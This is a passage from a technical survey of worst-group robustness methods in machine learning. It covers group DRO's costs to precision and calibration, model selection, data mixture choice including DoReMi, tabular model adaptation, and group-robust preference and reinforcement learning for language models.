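Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct. The table gives the lowest precision across labels. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

On MultiNLI, where the classes are equally common, the gain in worst-group accuracy has almost no drawbacks. The drawbacks are substantial on the other datasets, each of which has a rare label. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy and lowest precision moved in opposite directions across models, which they describe as a fundamental trade-off.

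The arithmetic is simple. In CheXpert, about 10% of the X-rays have the rarer label, "no finding". Suppose a model classifies 79% of the X-rays with each label correctly, which is about what group DRO achieves. The precision for the rare label is then

$$\frac{0.1\times0.79}{0.1\times0.79+0.9\times0.21}\approx 29\%$$

The model correctly classifies most patients in each class, but roughly seven in ten of those it labels disease-free have a finding. Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to those patients next, which worst-group accuracy doesn't measure.

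Calibration also gets worse, for a related reason. A model trained as if both labels were equally common will overestimate the probability of the rare label on data where that label is still rare.

Part of the improvement in worst-group accuracy may come from a change of threshold rather than a better model. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones, whatever the threshold. On the hospital notes, group DRO raises worst-group accuracy from 18.7% to 72.6%, but AUROC hardly changes, from 85.3% to 85.0%. Balanced softmax, which only corrects for the frequency of each label, reaches a similar worst-group accuracy of 73.1%. A practitioner might therefore get much of this gain by keeping the ERM model and lowering the probability threshold for predicting death.

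Whether a loss of average accuracy is worthwhile depends on how far the mixture will shift. In Słowik and Bottou's linear example, DRO lost 14 points on the majority and gained 24 on the minority. If the minority's share in use is $s$, the two models have equal accuracy when

$$14(1-s)=24s$$

which gives $s\approx0.37$. Below this share, ERM makes fewer errors overall. A designer may still prefer DRO because the errors would otherwise fall mainly on one group, but that is a judgement about fairness and not about accuracy.

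### Labels and model selection

Group labels improve most of the methods designed to use them. In the SubpopBench averages above, group DRO scores 7.3 points higher with attribute labels than without. ERM never trains on those labels, but it also scores 2.4 points higher in the column with labels, because settings are chosen differently there. Training with the labels therefore probably accounts for about five points of group DRO's gain.

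When a designer has no group labels, choosing which model to keep can matter as much as choosing a method. Yang and colleagues used different validation measures to decide when to stop training, then compared each resulting model with the one that had the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table shows the average drop in worst-group accuracy across six datasets, in percentage points.

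| Measure used to choose the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 |
| Average of the class accuracies | 2.7 |
| AUROC | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 |

Yang and colleagues report that, on average over all 12 datasets, choosing by overall accuracy led to a loss of 10.2 points, compared with 2.4 for choosing by worst-class accuracy. The loss from choosing by overall accuracy was especially large on CheXpert, at 30.9 points. Worst-class accuracy needs only ordinary labels, which every validation set has.

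Worst-class accuracy works well when the worst group belongs to a rare class and makes up a large part of it, but it can miss a group that is small even within its class. Blond men are about 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training set. In data with the same proportions, a model could misclassify all of them and lose only about six points of accuracy on the blond class. The criterion lost 5.0 points on CelebA, its largest loss among the six datasets.

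Selecting models by worst-class accuracy doesn't bring every method up to ERM's level either. In SubpopBench, JTT selected this way still scored only 48.3% on CelebA, compared with 57.6% for ERM.

Group labels for validation don't fully solve the problem of choosing settings when there are many groups. The lowest of 64 or 144 group accuracies may depend on a handful of images, which makes it a noisy criterion. Mussard and colleagues propose using the average accuracy of the $M$ worst groups instead, and tested this with subsampling on a dataset of textures. With four or more classes and styles, choosing settings by the average validation accuracy of the three worst groups gave higher worst-group test accuracy than choosing by the worst group alone. With eight, even overall accuracy was a slightly better criterion than worst-group accuracy. This doesn't contradict the SubpopBench result, because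 subsampling had already balanced the training data.

Tuning these methods takes computing time. Mussard and colleagues ran 15 trials for each method and configuration to find good settings, then five more to measure the result. Their main experiments used only small parts of the datasets but still took about 5,000 GPU hours.

### Choosing which data to collect

If the main problem is the composition of the training set, collecting more data might help more than changing the algorithm. Examples from rare groups can be expensive to collect, so instead of aiming for groups of equal size, Pan and colleagues ask which change in the proportions would improve accuracy fastest.

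Pan and colleagues use the Gaussian model in which many imbalanced training sets performed almost as well as a balanced one. The training proportions determine the best linear classifier, which in turn determines the accuracy on each group. They differentiate the average of the group accuracies with respect to the proportions to find the change that improves it fastest. To compute this gradient, a designer needs the current proportions and an estimate of how easily the features reveal the label and the attribute, but doesn't need to train a model on every candidate mixture. For many starting mixtures, the gradient doesn't point straight towards equal groups.

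The choice of average accuracy as the target matters. Suppose the core features and the attribute are equally easy to detect, as in Pan and colleagues' main calculation, and the classifier gives the attribute a weight of $\tau$ relative to the core features. If the two labels are equally common and the model has no bias towards either, the accuracy on a group is

$$\frac12\left[1+\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{1\pm\tau}{\sqrt{1+\tau^2}}\right)\right]$$

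where erf is the error function from statistics. The plus sign applies to groups in which the attribute agrees with the label, and the minus sign to those in which it disagrees. A balanced training set gives $\tau=0$ and an accuracy of 92.1% on every group. If the attribute agrees with the label in about 64% of the training data, $\tau$ rises to 0.1. The average of the group accuracies then falls only to 91.8%, but accuracy on the worst groups falls to 89.7%.

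Near the balanced mixture, the gains of one group almost cancel the losses of another, so the average barely changes while the worst group steadily gets worse. A training set can therefore be nearly optimal on average but noticeably worse than optimal for the worst group. Pan and colleagues chose the average because worst-group accuracy isn't smooth where a different group becomes the worst, which makes its gradient harder to use. They report that gradients based on either measure led to similar allocations in their experiments. They also suggest using the calculated proportions instead of equal group sizes when resampling data or retraining the last layer.

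## Do large pretrained models still need these methods?

Large pretrained models can still fail on rare groups. Broad pretraining data may give a model the features it needs to predict well on a rare group, such as the inner courtyards that identify schools in one region. But if a designer then fine-tunes the model by ERM on a skewed dataset, the average loss determines how much weight each feature gets.

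### Does more pretraining help the worst group?

Most networks tested on the standard benchmarks already start from pretrained weights. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, follows earlier work in using pretrained ResNet-50 for images and pretrained BERT for text. The models that show low worst-group accuracy under ERM on Waterbirds or MultiNLI are therefore mostly pretrained, though small by today's standards.

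Larger and more varied pretraining data seem to help. Yang and colleagues compared image networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K, the larger ImageNet-21K and the much larger SWAG collection, and found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently at each step. Supervised pretraining mostly did better than self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels. Architecture had no consistent effect.

The benefit also depends on what the pretraining data contain. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) describes linear classifiers fitted to frozen features from CLIP, a model pretrained on a huge collection of images. They recognised clean handwritten digits as well as networks trained from scratch, but lost accuracy much faster as the images became noisier. The paper attributes this to such noise being rare in CLIP's pretraining data. On strongly rotated digits, the classifiers using CLIP's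 features did much better than the networks trained from scratch. These tests introduced new conditions rather than changing the proportions of existing groups, but pretrained features might also work poorly for a rare group that looks unlike anything in the pretraining data.

Spurious correlations also affect models that answer questions about images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), accuracy was 31 to 50 percentage points lower on images with a misleading attribute than on images without one. The best score on the misleading images was 51%, about 11 points above random guessing. Prompting didn't fix the problem. Fine-tuning on a varied set of spurious correlations improved performance on others not in the training data, but increasing the share of such examples there reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included o4-mini and Llama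 3.2. The benchmark consists of cases chosen for their misleading attributes, so it doesn't measure how often such failures occur in use.

The composition of the fine-tuning data still matters when the pretrained model is strong. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies strong models fine-tuned on a weaker model's labels. When the weak model had learned from group-balanced data, a larger minority share in the strong model's fine-tuning data increased its advantage over the weak model, including on the worst group. When the weak model had learned the spurious correlation, more balanced fine-tuning data reduced that advantage. Presumably the weak model mislabels many minority examples, so adding more of them adds wrong labels.

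Pretrained features haven't made invariance penalties reliable either. In SubpopBench, IRM and MMD scored below ERM on average, even though the image networks were pretrained on ImageNet. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* constrains the network's embeddings (its internal features) to improve worst-group accuracy but, like SubpopBench, uses ResNet-50 and BERT. These results don't show how invariance training would affect much larger models.

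### Robust adaptation of tabular models

An October 2026 study of tabular data by Kim and colleagues provides stronger evidence about current models. They compared pretrained models with XGBoost, a decision-tree method without pretraining. Averaged over five datasets, worst-group accuracy was 46.0% for XGBoost and between 47.5% and 49.3% for six pretrained models, including two versions of TabPFN. Pretraining by itself therefore raised worst-group accuracy by at most about three points.

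Kim and colleagues' remedy, DR-TFM, changes how TabPFN weights its labelled training rows when it classifies a new one. The model represents the new row by a query vector $u$ and each training row by a key vector $k_i$. DR-TFM adjusts a small network $s$ that rescales each coordinate of the query, so that training row $i$ gets a weight proportional to

$$\exp\big(k_i^\top(u\odot s(u))\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate. Suppose the query is (2, 1) and two training rows have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without rescaling, the first row gets $e^{2-1}\approx2.7$ times the weight of the second. Scaling factors of 0.5 and 2 turn the query into (1, 2), and the second row then gets 2.7 times the weight of the first. This resembles the scaling half of FiLM, except that the factors depend on the row itself and not on a domain label.

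Only 8,320 parameters change, or 0.016% of the model, and the pretrained representations stay fixed. Kim and colleagues split the training data into context rows and rows for measuring the loss, then train the scaling network with one of two robust objectives. The first clusters the pretrained representations within each class and applies group DRO to the clusters. The second forms several subsets of the training data and uses the frozen model to predict labels from each subset. It then minimises the loss under the worst mixture of those predictions, while allowing for small changes in the inputs. Neither version uses true group labels, even to choose settings.

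In the simulation where TabPFN's median minority row had only 0.23 of its weight on its own group, adapting TabPFN with the first objective raised that share to 0.56 but lowered the share for majority rows from 0.97 to 0.64.

The five main datasets are Adult, Bank, Default, Shoppers and Taxi. A sixth, ACS Income, has data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, so a model can be tested on the state it was trained on and on a new one. Every task has two labels, and each group is one combination of a label and a value of a binary attribute. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the mean weights all groups equally.

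| Method | Five datasets: mean | Five datasets: worst group | Income, same state: worst group | Income, new state: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 |
| GEORGE | 72.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| TabPFN | 73.8 | 47.9 | 66.8 | 64.2 |
| TabPFN, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.9 | 48.0 | 67.5 | 64.3 |
| DR-TFM, clusters | 79.3 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| DR-TFM, multiple sources | 79.1 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 71.9 |

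GEORGE, an older method, also applies group DRO to clusters of learned features but doesn't start from a pretrained tabular model. It achieves much of the improvement on the five main datasets, and DR-TFM adds almost ten points.

The training objective mattered far more than the choice of parameters to train. Training the scaling network gave a worst-group accuracy on the five datasets of 47.3% with ERM and 72.6% with group DRO. Updating the whole model gave 48.0% and 69.0%. The pretrained features must already have contained much of the information needed for the rare groups, since switching to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by about 25 points without changing those features.

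The gains on ACS Income are smaller and less consistent. In Massachusetts, where TabPFN already had a worst-group accuracy of 77.0%, adaptation lowered it to 70.9% with clusters and 72.8% with multiple sources. The mean in the table doesn't measure accuracy on data with the original proportions. That accuracy may have fallen, as it did for group DRO on the hospital notes in SubpopBench.

However, adaptation took only about 24 seconds per result, including the search for settings, compared with 214 seconds for ordinary fine-tuning. The cluster version also raised worst-group accuracy on the five datasets by an average of 19 points across four other pretrained models.

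### DoReMi: using DRO to choose the training mixture

Language-model developers face a related problem before fine-tuning, when they decide how much text to take from each source. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to set these proportions:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO over the sources, and average the source weights over the course of training.
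3. Train the large model in the ordinary way on data resampled with those average weights.

The proxy minimises the worst *excess* loss over the reference model:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\alpha\ \sum_i\alpha_i\big[L_i(\theta)-L_i^{\text{ref}}\big]$$

Here $L_i$ is the average loss per token (a word or part of a word) on source $i$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one. As with regret, subtracting a reference loss stops the method from giving text a high weight just because it is unpredictable. Suppose the proxy has losses of 5.0, 3.0 and 1.0 on three sources, and the reference model has losses of 4.9, 2.5 and 1.0. Ordinary group DRO would favour the first source, but DoReMi favours the second because its excess loss is the largest, at 0.5. With Xie and colleagues' step size of 1, one update changes equal weights to about 0.29, 0.44 and 0.27.

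In tests on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, the method used models with 280 million parameters to set the mixture for one with 8 billion. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed to train the large one. The share of Pile-CC, a varied set of web pages, rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of scientific papers from ArXiv fell from 11% to 0.4%. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and the model reached the baseline's accuracy in 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

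Those are gains in average performance and speed, but Xie and colleagues also report log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It fell from 1.71 to 1.46 on the worst source and from 1.64 to 1.40 on average across sources, so the gap between the two narrowed only slightly. The model improved on all 22 sources, even those whose share of the training data had fallen. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and that training on the sources in between helps with the rest.

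DRO was more useful for choosing the data than for training the model. At 1 billion parameters, the worst-source log-perplexity was 2.11 for the DRO-trained proxy, 1.94 for a standard model, and 1.92 for a standard model trained on the proxy's mixture. Xie and colleagues suspect that reweighting the loss works less well than resampling the data, especially in larger models. The mixture also varied with the proxy's size. The 1-billion-parameter proxy put more weight on a different collection of web text, and its mixture improved the 8-billion-parameter model less.

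### Groups of annotators and groups of problems

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. In direct preference optimisation, the model learns to make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a reference model. Because this is also ERM training, a large group of annotators can dominate the average loss.

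Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the worst group's loss instead. They draw groups in proportion to their size and multiply the chosen group's weight by

$$\exp\!\left(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the example, $N_g$ the group's number of examples and $N$ the total. The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for drawing small groups less often. Apart from this correction, it is the group DRO update.

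The method also puts the group's name or description in the prompt, so it combines DRO with conditioning. Conditioning matters when one group prefers response A to a question and another prefers B. If the model doesn't know which group is asking, it can't satisfy both, and under the usual logistic loss, DRO alone would leave its preference between the two responses the same as the reference model's. Knowing the group lets the model give each its preferred answer.

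Ramesh and colleagues tested this on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 examples per country. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, to prefer each country's most common answer over a randomly chosen alternative. A version of their method with a squared loss achieved lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than the same training without group weights. Before preference training, the model was least accurate on the two groups whose weights later increased. However, the experiment treats each country's most common answer as correct, so it doesn't protect minorities within a country.

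Simulations by Ramesh and colleagues separate the effect of group size from that of difficulty. When the groups differed only in size, fixed weights based on size came close to the robust method. When the groups were equally large but had different preferences, fixed weights had no effect, but the robust method's adaptive weights still helped. They expect the method to have little advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

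In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply group DRO to reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. They group mathematics problems by the model's recent success rate. One version of their method gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. The other changes how many attempts each group gets while keeping the overall average fixed. Their analysis implies that the number of attempts should grow with the square root of the variance in the training signal, so a group with four times the variance should get twice as many attempts.

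The main results measure overall performance. The table shows how often, in per cent, at least one of eight attempts was correct for three sizes of the Qwen3 language model.

| Model size (parameters) | Standard training | Reweighted problems | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Panaganti and colleagues did measure worst-group accuracy in a smaller experiment on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. On a single attempt, it was 33.9% with standard training, 37.7% with class-based group DRO and 39.6% with their reweighting. The difficulty groups in the main experiments aren't fixed subpopulations, since a problem changes group as the model improves. Those experiments use group DRO to direct training effort and don't test whether a model can cope with changed group proportions.

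### Conditioning on the source of a text

Language models can be conditioned on domain during pretraining by showing them where each text comes from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. The model can use the domain to predict the text but isn't trained to predict the domain. For the last 10% of training, they leave the domains out so that the model also learns to work without them.

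Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on text with addresses, then removed the addresses in a final stage. It averaged 56.7% on ten tasks, compared with 55.7% for standard training on the same 160 billion tokens. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to match it. Across tasks, the effect ranged from a gain of 5.2 points to a loss of 1.6, and they trained only one model per setting. When they kept the addresses throughout training, the average without addresses at test time fell to 50.3%, so the final stage is essential if the source will be unknown in use.

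Replacing each address with a random string worked equally well. The model apparently needs only a signal of which documents come from the same source, much as a domain code distinguishes hospitals without describing them. Keeping only the most common addresses reduced the benefit, so rare sources must contribute to it. But Gao and colleagues measured average task performance, not how well the model handles text from rare sources.

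Starting the prompt with an address can also steer the trained model. With no examples in the prompt, accuracy on questions that require common sense was 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content.

Later studies found that the type of metadata matters. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), full web addresses let a model match standard training on 100 billion tokens after 60 billion, but quality scores and labels for topic or format didn't speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports the same speedup with other metadata if it is fine-grained. This may explain why Gao and colleagues succeeded with specific topic descriptions such as "technology leader biography". Combining addresses with fine-grained quality scores gave no additional benefit.

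Training with metadata can also make a model worse. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tests the method on artificial languages, where the researchers know the hidden rules behind each text. Models trained with metadata were worse at inferring those rules from short prompts. With longer prompts, they inferred the rules about as well as models trained without metadata and did better on downstream tasks. A model trained with metadata may therefore need more text to infer the source when no metadata is given, which could especially hurt its performance on rare sources when prompts are short.
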